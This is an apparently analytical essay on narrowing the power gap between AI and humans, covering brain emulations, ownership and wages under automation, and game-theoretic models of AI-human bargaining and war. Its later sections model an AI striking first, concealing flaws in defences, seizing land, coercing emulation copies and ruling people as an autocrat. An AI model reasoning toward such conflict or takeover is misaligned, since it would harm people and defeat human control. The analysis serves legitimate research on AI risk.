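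GMcGowan replies that biology inspired a lot of early AI research but seems to have contributed little recently. AI's rapid progress since 2022 supports this, and suggests that *δ* may be small. But that progress also makes emulation less likely to come first, so *p* is small too. One reader of the post thinks emulation before AGI is so unlikely that the main effect of funding it would be to speed up AI. Given how far behind emulation is, this view seems more likely to be right about any research into how neurons learn. Scanning research may be less harmful, since a map of a brain's connections doesn't show how they change.

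### Other ways to narrow the gap

Obedient AI is the way to add thinking power to the human side that takes by far the least hardware, since the chips needed for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading model. People can already use such copies to review code, monitor other AI systems and look for security flaws. But the copies would have to stay obedient in a conflict with other AI, and their owners would have to use them for purposes that other people share. If the copies and the hostile systems were trained similarly, they might also have the same faults.

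Emulations might be more trustworthy in such a conflict, and people could still build them after AI arrived. Salamon raises the possibility of using a partly controlled AI to create emulations, which would then help to design more sophisticated AI. This order would avoid decades of human-led neuroscience that AI developers could exploit, and AI would do most of the expensive research. But developers would have to stop at AI that could solve the remaining problems in neuroscience and was still weak enough to control. They would then have to avoid building anything stronger until the work was done, perhaps 7 to 20 months on the memo's schedule. They would also need a way to check that the AI hadn't tampered with the emulations or used what it learned about brains to improve itself.

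In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom says he would perhaps prefer to enhance biological humans first, through genetic engineering and through institutions that improve collective intelligence and wisdom. He thinks machines would then overtake people sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks enhancement would be worthwhile on balance, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition. In the formula, enhancement would lower *a* without narrowing the gap much.

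Genetic enhancement is slow, though. A child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to start a research career before about 2050, so anyone relying on this route must assume that AI will take at least that long. Better institutions could help sooner, as could high-bandwidth links between brains and computers. Another reader of GMcGowan's post thought such links might arrive long before digital people, and GMcGowan answered that anyone who wanted the links should work on them directly.

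Slower AI development would delay the widening of the gap and give people longer to prepare, though it wouldn't make the human side more powerful. It requires no breakthrough in neuroscience, but companies and governments would have to keep to a slowdown when their rivals might not. OpenAI's halts in 2026 are only weak evidence that they would, because one company imposed those halts on itself, for weeks at most.

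Delay also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want speed, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying. Other catastrophes could also happen during the delay. If these had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, a ten-year delay would be safer overall if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to below about 19.2%. In the earlier example, emulations had to cut it to 11%.

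Putting emulation first would probably require slowing AI development. If AGI is five to ten years away and human emulation won't arrive until the late 2040s at the earliest, governments would have to hold AI back for more than a decade. They could spend that time working on the control problem directly, without adding the risks of a second new kind of mind.

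## How ownership and growth divide resources when property is secure

People could end up with a tiny share of the world's resources without any catastrophe if AI systems, or the few people who owned them, earned and saved more than everyone else year after year. To test this, suppose that property is completely secure, so that courts enforce every contract and nobody steals, fights or seizes anything. Greater capability then brings in more resources only if someone pays for the work, and the payment goes to whoever owns the AI.

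### Who would own the AI

If nearly everyone owns shares in AI, its earnings go to nearly everyone, however capable it becomes. If a few people own it, they get most of the earnings, and everyone else depends on wages, other savings and transfers. If AI systems hold property themselves, they can keep what they earn, and people receive only what AI pays for their work, land and capital.

Ownership today is concentrated. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and it would gain little value from automation because a house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone build robots.

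The law generally treats AI systems as the property of people and companies, and several American states have made this explicit. Idaho enacted a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five other states that June. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September.

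Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Several sponsors of these bills want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and the sponsors aren't mainly worried about who will own the economy. But a ban on AI ownership would also prevent AI from accumulating wealth in its own name for as long as the ban lasted.

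AI could still control property that people own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold money and computers, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The proposal would need new law, since Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be natural persons. The human owners would be entitled to the profits, but the AI managers could decide how much to reinvest and in what.

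### Wages when machines can do all work

Most people live mainly on wages, and so far the growth of capital has tended to raise them. Trammell and Patel explain why using the example of hammers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so each extra hammer adds less than the last, while each pair of hands becomes more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%.

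Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots can then operate the tools that people would otherwise have to operate, so extra capital stays useful as it accumulates, and its share of income rises towards 100%. If even a few important services still needed people, labour's share might grow instead, because spending on those services would rise as everything else became cheap.

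Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages. His model has two premises: a finite amount of computing can eventually do any kind of work that people do, and the world's stock of computing grows without limit. "Computing" here includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires. The quantity *X* of any type of work is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour devoted to it, *Q* is the computing devoted to it, and *α* is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour.

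Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the quantity of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Energy and food production are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while that quantity and value both stay bounded, as may be true of crafts and hospitality. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

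Once machines do the bottleneck work, a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace her:

*W* ≤ *A* × *C*.

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of computing would produce, and *C* is the number of units needed to do the most computationally demanding work a given worker can do. Suppose replacing an hour of an electrician's work takes 50 units, each of which could produce $2 of output elsewhere. No employer would then pay the electrician more than $100 an hour. In the long run *A* settles at a constant, so her wage stops rising even if the economy becomes a million times larger. People whose work is never automated earn less than this limit, because at a higher wage employers would save money by automating their work.

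Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, though perhaps slowly. The share can't exceed the computing needed to replace all human workers divided by the sum of that and the world's actual computing. If replacing one person takes 10^15 operations per second, replacing 8 billion takes 8 × 10^24. The 100 million H100s that AI 2027 forecast for the end of 2027 could perform about 10^23 at peak speed, so the ceiling on labour's share would still be about 99%. If the stock of chips doubled every two years, the ceiling would fall to 10% in about 19 years and to 1% in about 26. It would fall faster if better software reduced the computing needed to replace each person.

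Wages could follow very different paths in the meantime, depending on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, machines take over gradually, total wages rise continuously, and workers move to tasks that are still expensive to automate. If computing is plentiful and software is the limit, each advance can change wages suddenly. A translator might earn a large premium for the one kind of document that machines can't handle, then lose the whole premium as soon as they can.

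Restrepo argues that total wages still end up at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before. Their output would be worth as much as their old wages. In a competitive economy, wages equal what workers add to output, and moving workers around cannot increase total output. So the group must already add at least as much where it is, and earn at least its old wages. But the argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them.

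Trammell and Patel don't contradict this, since they accept that wages under full automation may be very high in absolute terms. But they are less confident than Restrepo that the gains can be shared. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income or treating computing as a public resource. Trammell and Patel argue that a steep worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would be hard to enforce because robot factories could move almost anywhere.

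In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complains that Trammell and Patel's argument combines many separate issues, such as how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The second issue can greatly affect how much owners keep. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, so an owner who earned 35% a year on chips would have to spend most of it on replacements.

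### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if AI is better than people at everything, both can usually gain from trade. Suppose an AI and a human worker can each write reports and do household repairs.

| | Reports in an hour | Repairs in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

In the time each takes to do one repair, the AI could write 50 reports and the person could write half a report. She therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, although the AI is ten times faster at them. If they trade ten reports for each repair, she can do two repairs in an hour and exchange them for 20 reports, when she could have written only one. The AI gives up 20 reports for the two repairs instead of the 100 it would give up by doing them itself.

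Any price for a repair between half a report and 50 reports benefits both sides. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger, it produces both goods and its costs set the price. If AI does so much work that it also does some repairs itself, competition for human workers pushes the price up to 50 reports. The worker then earns 100 reports an hour, which is the value of the AI time she saves.

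She may still be unable to live on what she earns. Suppose she earns 800 reports in an eight-hour day, and food and a room cost 400. If companies then want farmland and electricity for data centres, they might bid up her living costs to 1,000 reports a day. She would still earn far more through trade than the eight reports a day she could write on her own, but she would starve without savings or help.

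Her wage can also fall. If AI learns to do 200 repairs an hour and could still write 1,000 reports in that time instead, it gives up only five reports for each repair, so she can earn at most ten reports an hour. If it learns to do 2,000 repairs an hour, it gives up half a report for each repair, the same as she does, and neither side gains from trade.

Trade can also fail because the two sides can't make a deal. People who think AI would have no use for humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning inside pipes. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, less than a human cleaner would charge. But people can't explain the job to the ants, or even offer a colony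 a plate of honey to leave the house.

AI can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as an answer to that worry. AI can gain from hiring people who have no unique skill, as long as it has something better to do with its own time.

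However, the AI would hire someone only if the time saved were worth more than the trouble of hiring them. If explaining the job and checking the work took the AI twelve minutes for every hour the person worked, it would produce 200 fewer reports, twice what her two repairs are worth, so it would do the repairs itself.

### How shares change over time

People who can't live on wages could live on investments, as Hanson expects biological humans to do in a world of emulations. What fraction of the world's wealth they keep depends on how fast each side's wealth grows. If humans start with wealth *H* that grows at rate *g*, and AI starts with wealth *A* that grows at rate *h*, the human share after *t* years is

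*s*(*t*) = *H*e^(*gt*) / (*H*e^(*gt*) + *A*e^(*ht*)).

The same formula works if *A* belongs to a handful of AI company founders and *H* to everyone else.

Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth (*H*) and AI with 10% (*A*), and that human wealth grows at 5% a year (*g*) and AI's at 15% (*h*). The shares become equal when e^((*h* − *g*)*t*) = *H*/*A* = 9, which takes about 22 years. Human wealth has tripled by then. After 50 years, humans are twelve times as rich as at the start and own 5.7% of the total.

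The formula contains no term for ability. Being more capable increases a party's share only if it makes that party's wealth grow faster, and spending less can have the same effect. If wealth earns a return *r* and its owner spends a fraction *c* of it each year, it grows at *r* − *c*. Suppose humans and AI both earn 15%, but humans spend 10% of their wealth each year and AI spends nothing. Human wealth then grows at 5% and AI's at 15%, as in the example. If humans also spent nothing, they would keep their 90% forever, however much more capable AI was.

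Trammell and Patel give similar conditions for stable inequality. Everyone must pay the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same return. They doubt the last two will hold. Rich people tend to save more, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that small savers can't buy into. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel argue that in the long run, almost everything would belong to people who started out very rich, saved patiently and took the right amount of risk.

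Whether AI could earn higher returns than its human competitors depends on who the best investment advisers work for. Trammell and Patel expect that investors with equal budgets will be able to buy equally good advice from AI. Beren is less hopeful, arguing in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new kinds of capital that existing owners don't understand, in new companies they don't know about. AI systems would understand this new economy better than the people investing in it, and could keep some of the gains.

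Even small losses of this kind would add up. If both sides earned and saved at the same rates, but 1% of human wealth passed to AI each year through bad deals and managers who spend company money on their own aims, the human share would halve about every 69 years. A commenter on the essay replies that people with reliably loyal AI would not have this disadvantage, because their AI would understand the economy just as well and would work to keep them rich. On this view, the ability gap between humans and AI would do little economic harm as long as people could trust their AI.

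Beren's main historical evidence is the European aristocracy. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within a century or two they were minor players. Other commenters disagree about whether their descendants did badly, since many surviving noble families are still rich. Both sides could be right, because a family can stay rich while its share of a much larger economy shrinks. The comparison is also imperfect evidence about a world with secure property, because many aristocrats lost their land to revolution or land reform rather than competition.

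A tax could hold the shares steady. In the example, humans and AI have equal wealth after 22 years. If the government then took 5% of AI's wealth each year and gave it to humans, who invested it, both would grow at 10% a year and each would keep half. But if AI's owners could move their capital to a country without the tax, the shares would diverge again.

People can own a shrinking share of wealth without becoming poor. Bostrom describes a future in which most people live meagrely off savings or state subsidies, unable to afford the technology around them. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide from the reading group on his book, calls this unlikely and argues that people with some capital would do well if they kept most of it and their population didn't grow too much. If human wealth grows at 5% a year and the population at 1%, wealth per person grows at about 4%, which is enough to maintain living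 standards as long as rents and other living costs don't rise faster.

### Emulations as a third owner

The law might not let emulations own anything. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) defines AI to include software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning. That appears to cover an emulation, even one with the memories of an Ohio homeowner. If emulations couldn't hold property, the wealth they produced would go to whoever owned them.

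Suppose instead that each emulation counts as the same person as the original, as Sotala suggests it might, and keeps that person's property. Let emulations start with 10% of all wealth, AI with 10% and biological humans with 80%. Biological humans' wealth again grows at 5% a year and AI's at 15%. The table shows each group's share after 50 years for three growth rates of emulations' wealth.

| Growth of emulations' wealth | Biological humans | Emulations | AI |
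|---|---|---|---|
| No emulations (humans start with 90%) | 5.7% | – | 94.3% |
| 5% a year | 5.1% | 0.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% a year | 4.7% | 7.2% | 88.0% |
| 15% a year | 2.6% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

Emulations that save no more than biological humans don't reduce AI's share. If emulations save as much as AI, they and biological humans together keep just over half of everything, but biological humans' own share is less than half what it would have been without emulations. Biological humans become twelve times richer in every row. The last row could be the best or the worst for them, depending on the emulations' loyalties and how the price of land changes.

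A faithful emulation would find it very hard to save as much as AI. At the 2026 memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one would cost about $350 million a year. If it worked nonstop at five times human speed and earned a senior professional's $200 for each hour it experienced, it would make less than $9 million a year. It would have to live off investments, and if those earned 15% a year, it would need about $7 billion for its wealth to grow at even 10%. A cheaper human-like mind on eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year to run and would need only $2.8 million. But people would have less reason to treat it as the heir to any particular person's property.

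Making copies would divide the money among more minds. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposes that all copies of a person form a single "citizen unit", which could make unlimited copies but would have to support them. If such a unit's wealth grew at 10% a year and its membership at 12%, each copy would become about 2% poorer every year.

Emulations could save money by pausing, which biological humans can't do. An emulation that paused for 20 years would spend almost nothing, while investments earning 15% a year would grow twentyfold. But it would do no work for the human side during that time, and it would have to trust someone else with the money.

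## Whether a smaller gap makes conflict less likely or less costly for humans

If no court could make AI systems return what they took, or stop people from seizing an AI's computers, each side would keep only what it could defend or bargain for. Whether a smaller power disparity leads to better outcomes for humans (the outcome premise) would then depend on how likely the two sides are to fight and how much people would lose with or without a fight.

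### Deals that both sides prefer to war

War destroys things, so two sides that know how a war would probably end should be able to agree on a split that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that explaining war requires explaining why they sometimes fail to agree. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

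The same reasoning applies to AI and humans. Let the total value of everything they both want be 1, let *p* be AI's chance of winning a war, and let *c* be the harm war does to each side, whoever wins. War is worth *p* − *c* to AI and 1 − *p* − *c* to humans, so both sides prefer peace if it gives AI a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*. The table assumes that *c* is 0.1.

| AI's chance of winning | Value of war to humans | Human share under a deal |
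|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 60% | 30% | 30–50% |
| 90% | 0% | 0–20% |

In this simple model, humans get better terms when the gap is smaller, but the size of the gap doesn't affect whether they have to fight. The range of possible deals is 20 percentage points wide in every row, so the two sides have as much to gain from avoiding war at 90% as at 50%.

Fearon measures the cost of war, *c*, relative to what a side could gain by winning. An AI that wanted little of what people own would therefore have a high *c* and little reason to fight, however strong it was. But an AI that did want those things might be so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), limits his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power because he thinks bargaining models stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger,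 just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

Suppose AI has a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1% of the total by fighting. It would refuse any share below 98.9%, so humans could get at most 1.1% in a peaceful deal. War might never happen, because humans would give up nearly everything without a fight. A smaller gap could therefore make war more likely and still leave humans better off.

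### Disagreement about who would win

Overconfidence can rule out a deal. If both players in Fearon's example are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and $100 can't be split to give both that much. In the version with AI and humans, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + 2*c*, or 120% when *c* is 0.1. For example, if AI puts its chance at 90%, no deal is possible if people put theirs above 30%.

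Goldstein expects large disagreements about the chance of military victory, because nobody can easily estimate it from an AI's test scores and there has been no earlier war between AI and humans to learn from. AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions developers tested them in, and weapons that work against people, such as germs, may do nothing to software. He also expects people to be overconfident, because those used to obedient AI may not take it seriously as an opponent.

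Even if a war is hard to predict, the two sides may not disagree about it, since both might be equally unsure. Goldstein answers that AI and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon would call this a failure of full rationality. He argues that perfectly rational sides disagree only if one of them knows something the other doesn't, and that they could then share the information unless one had a reason to hide it. An AI that had found a flaw in a country's defences would have such a reason, because if it revealed the flaw to prove its strength, the country would fix it.

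A smaller gap might make these errors more likely. People could easily overrate their chances by 20 percentage points against a near equal, but could hardly do so against an opponent they knew to be a thousand times stronger. Emulations would also be an untested force, so both sides would have to guess how much difference they made.

### Why rapid change can cause a war

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning may still fight if one of them will soon be much stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses situations in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't bind itself to keep it later. AI that was growing stronger might promise people a generous share for ever, but it could demand new terms once it had the power to win a war over them.

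Suppose AI and humans divide 1 unit of resources every period, and each values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now. A permanent income of 1 unit a period is then worth 10 units today. AI has a 60% chance of winning a war this period and a 95% chance in any later period, and each side loses 10% of everything if they fight.

- If humans fight now, they can expect a permanent 0.3 units a period (1 − 0.6 − 0.1), worth 3.0 today.
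- If they wait, AI can give them at most the whole unit this period. From the next period, AI could get 0.85 a period by fighting (0.95 − 0.1), so it won't leave humans more than 0.15. That future income is worth 1.35 today, so humans get at most 2.35 in total.

Humans therefore do better by fighting now, even though both sides would be better off with a binding promise of 0.4 units a period. Fighting might mean bombing data centres or only trying to switch them off. An AI that foresaw the attack might strike first.

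If *p*′ is AI's chance in the next period and *δ* is the value of a unit one period from now, humans prefer to fight when

*δp*′ − *p* > (1 + *δ*)*c*.

In the example, this happens if AI's chance of winning will rise above about 88%. When both sides are very patient (*δ* is close to 1), humans fight if AI's chance will rise by more than 2*c*, the two sides' combined costs of war. In Powell's general version, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war.

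A slower change could prevent the war. If AI's chance of winning rose from 60% to 77.5% and then to 95%, humans could receive everything for two periods instead of one. Waiting would then be worth up to 3.1, slightly more than the 3.0 from fighting. If AI's chance had been 95% all along, humans would have no reason to attack, although they could expect only 0–15% of the total. So the most dangerous time may be before the gap peaks, while humans can still win but expect to lose that ability soon.

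Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to rise quickly. Developers can make AI more capable with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may help improve itself. He therefore proposes capping gains in AI capability and limiting AI's role in AI research.

The terms of a deal can also shift the balance of power. Israel and its neighbours faced this problem over the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage in any later dispute. Goldstein thinks off-switches and self-improvement would create the same problem between AI and humans. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let AI improve itself.

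Powell finds that such disputes needn't end in war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. When war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, a single concession must raise a side's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. If *d* is 20%, that is 25 percentage points. Handing over one data centre among thousands would probably change the chance of winning by much less than that, but giving up the only working off-switch could change it by more.

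A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other side a chance to attack first. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, and being struck first lowers it by *f*. If *f* is greater than *c*, no peaceful split is safe from attack. With *c* at 0.1, a surprise attack that raised the attacker's chance from 50% to just over 60% would be enough to make every split unsafe. Emulations could reduce this advantage by responding to attacks faster than biological people can. But if most of the human side's strength depended on a few large data centres, those would be a tempting target.

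Maintaining peace may also cost more than fighting a war. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose humans could keep 40% of all resources, but only by spending 15% of the total on defence in every period. They would be left with 25%, less than the 30% they could expect from war. At the 2026 memo's central estimate, a thousand faithful emulations would cost about $350 billion a year to run, so a balance of power that depended on them could be expensive.

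The people who choose war may not be the ones it harms. In another of Powell's models, leaders fight because victory would help them stay in power. Suppose humans could have 35% of all resources by agreement, or a 40% chance of winning the 80% that would survive a war. War would give humans as a whole 32% on average, so the deal is better for them. But suppose also that the ruling group gets 70% of whatever humans have if it stays in power and 30% if it doesn't. If the group has only a 20% chance of staying in power under peace but would be certain to stay after a victory, it can expect about 13% of all resources from the deal and about 22% from war. Goldstein similarly warns that leaders might start a conflict with AI to distract voters from lost jobs.

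### Keeping a war limited

A war that both sides tried to limit would harm people much less than one in which each tried to destroy the other. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides show restraint, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too.

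Human enemies often limit a war without negotiating, by observing limits that both recognise, such as a river, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A country that spares enemy cities can hope the enemy will spare its own. AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

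Goldstein proposes, among other remedies, making AI more like humans. He suggests separating civilian AI from military AI, giving some systems physical bodies, and setting aside territory for an AI state, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests that the two sides could publish lists matching each human city to a group of AI computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking. He favours better measurement of AI's abilities and a variety of AI designs, which would make it harder for AI systems to act together against people.

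Emulations would have the same physical needs as AI, so they may be less suited to mediating between AI and biological humans than they seem. Both emulations and AI would want to protect data centres and power stations, and they might easily agree not to attack them. A ban on biological weapons would protect only biological people, who would have to rely on the emulations' goodwill to get one.

Goldstein also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they would lose valuable trade by going to war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which he wrote with the legal scholar Peter Salib, models the relationship between AI and humans as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages would make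 peace more valuable to both sides, because they could then make many small, profitable deals.

Suppose each side gets a payoff of 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If peaceful trade adds 4 to each side's payoff, mutual peace gives each side 7, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack (1 instead of 0), so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Trade has to be worth at least 2 to each side to remove the gain from attacking a peaceful partner, and it might not be worth that much to an AI that could do everything more efficiently itself.

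### When AI is too strong to punish

Even an AI that people couldn't hurt might not take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people but wants a resource they produce, in this case zinc, which it needs to make paperclips.

In the first version, people can still punish the AI, such as by fining it or cutting off its electricity, but they will do so only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. Suppose people lose 10 units from a theft and would lose 15 from punishing it. The AI knows they won't respond, so it steals. If emulations reduced the loss from punishing to 12, the AI would still steal, but if they reduced it to 9, the AI would trade instead. A modest narrowing of the gap could therefore have no effect or prevent the theft, depending on whether it made the threat of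 punishment credible.

Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay.

In the third version, one AI controls everything and people can't leave. It still has a reason to let them keep some of what they make, because people who expect to lose everything will produce little. Suppose it can tax them 4 units a period indefinitely, or seize 10 units now and get 1 a period afterwards. If it values each period's income at 0.9 of the previous period's, taxation is worth 40 units and seizure 19. Taxation is worth more whenever that fraction is above two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would govern like a self-interested autocrat.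 He adds that the same reasoning would apply if it enslaved people, since it would want healthy and educated slaves if they produced more.

In the last version, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Paying is worthwhile for the AI if later trade, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and doing something else.

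In these models, the worst outcome for people occurs only when they can't punish or escape the AI and it doesn't care about the future. Thompson warns that if developers make AI short-sighted to discourage it from seeking power, a powerful AI could become more destructive.

All of this depends on people continuing to produce something that AI wants. If the AI in the taxation example could clear people off their land, build data centres there and earn 5 units a period, it would prefer seizure however patient it was. Thompson replies that an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on work that people can do, but this doesn't explain why it would leave people land that it could use more productively.

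Emulations could make biological people less safe. An AI that wanted human labour would have less reason to keep biological people productive, because it could get that labour from emulations, which take up less land. Emulations would also find it harder to withhold their work, because an AI that had seized an emulation's file could restart it from a moment when it was cooperating, or try different threats on thousands of copies until one worked.

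### What wars between states suggest

Political scientists have tested whether war is more common between states of equal or unequal power. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers fought each other only when a challenger was overtaking the leader. In a 1992 study of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, Stuart Bremer found that war was more likely when neither side was overwhelmingly stronger, although sharing a border mattered more.

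These findings count against the idea that a smaller gap makes war less likely, but they don't show that weaker states do better under a stronger neighbour. A weak state may give up territory or independence because it knows it would lose a war, and this would count as peace in a study that counts only wars. Organski and Kugler's result also can't separate the effect of equal power from that of rapid change, because a challenger that is overtaking the leader is both close to it in power and still rising.

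Individual cases fit the explanation based on rapid change. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger. But historians know these cases because someone attacked, and many other powers must have watched a rival grow and done nothing. Goldstein also reports that preventive war is less likely when the rising side has little chance of overtaking the leader, or when it is content with existing arrangements, perhaps because it profits from trade.

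The history of relations between states offers little evidence about power shifts as fast as those AI might bring. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare". Even an economy growing by 10% a year takes about seven years to double. An AI workforce could double when new data centres opened, so a shift that takes states a generation might take AI a year or two.

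Civil wars may be a closer comparison, because AI systems would run on computers in the same countries as the people they were fighting. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, while wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. A long war could be much harder on people, who need food, water and hospitals, than on AI with its own protected power supply.

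If AI had a 60% chance of winning a war, and the fighting would do damage worth 30% of all resources to humans and 10% to AI, humans would accept as little as 10% of all resources to avoid it. If the damage to each side were worth 10%, they would refuse anything below 30%. So humans can be in a weak bargaining position even with a good chance of winning, if they would suffer more from the fighting.

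### How a poorer side can gain from conflict

The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the term "paradox of power" for the tendency of poorer contestants in a conflict to improve their position relative to richer ones. A poor side gives up little production by fighting and may gain a large share of what its rival produces.

In a simple version of his model, two sides have 100 units of resources between them and spend some on fighting and the rest on production. Each side's share of the total output equals its share of the total spending on fighting. If humans have 30 units and AI has 70, each side's best choice is to spend 25 on fighting. They produce 50 units in total and get 25 each. The result would be the same if humans had 40 units and AI had 60.

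Even a very poor side can do well. If humans have 1 unit of resources and AI has 99, humans put their whole unit into fighting and AI's best response is to put in 9. AI produces 90 units with the rest, and humans get a tenth of them, which is nine times what they started with. AI could reduce their share by fighting more, but it would lose more in production than it gained from a larger share.

| Humans' starting resources | Spent on fighting by both sides | Humans' final income |
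|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 9 | 30 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 40 | 50 | 25 |

People gain most from narrowing the gap when it is very large, and gain nothing from narrowing it further once they have a quarter of all resources. The two sides also waste more on fighting as they become more equal, up to half of all resources.

This depends on small forces being able to keep something. Suppose instead that shares depend on the fourth power of what each side spends, so that a side that spends twice as much as its opponent gets 16 times the share. Humans who start with 1 unit then end up with about 0.8, and AI has to spend only about 3 units to bring this about. A war against software might be this decisive if one undiscovered flaw let AI disable every defence at once. Emulations could then help humans more by making their defences more varied, and so the conflict less decisive,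 than by adding to their resources.

### What emulations would change

Emulations could affect AI's chance of winning a war now, its chance of winning one later, or how fast that chance changes. The table uses the earlier example, with the same discounting and costs of war, and assumes emulations are loyal to humans.

| Effect of emulations | AI's chance now | AI's chance next period | Value to humans of fighting now | Most they can get by waiting |
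|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emulations | 60% | 95% | 3.0 | 2.35 |
| They help only now | 40% | 95% | 5.0 | 2.35 |
| They help now and a little later | 50% | 90% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| They help only later | 60% | 85% | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| They spread AI's rise over two periods | 60% | 77.5%, then 95% | 3.0 | 3.1 |

If emulations help humans now but not later, humans have a stronger reason to attack. Fighting is then worth 2.65 units more than waiting, compared with 0.65 without emulations. Humans can still expect to do better, with 5.0 units instead of 3.0, but only by fighting a war they have a 40% chance of losing. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding human extinction might prefer a smaller but safer share.

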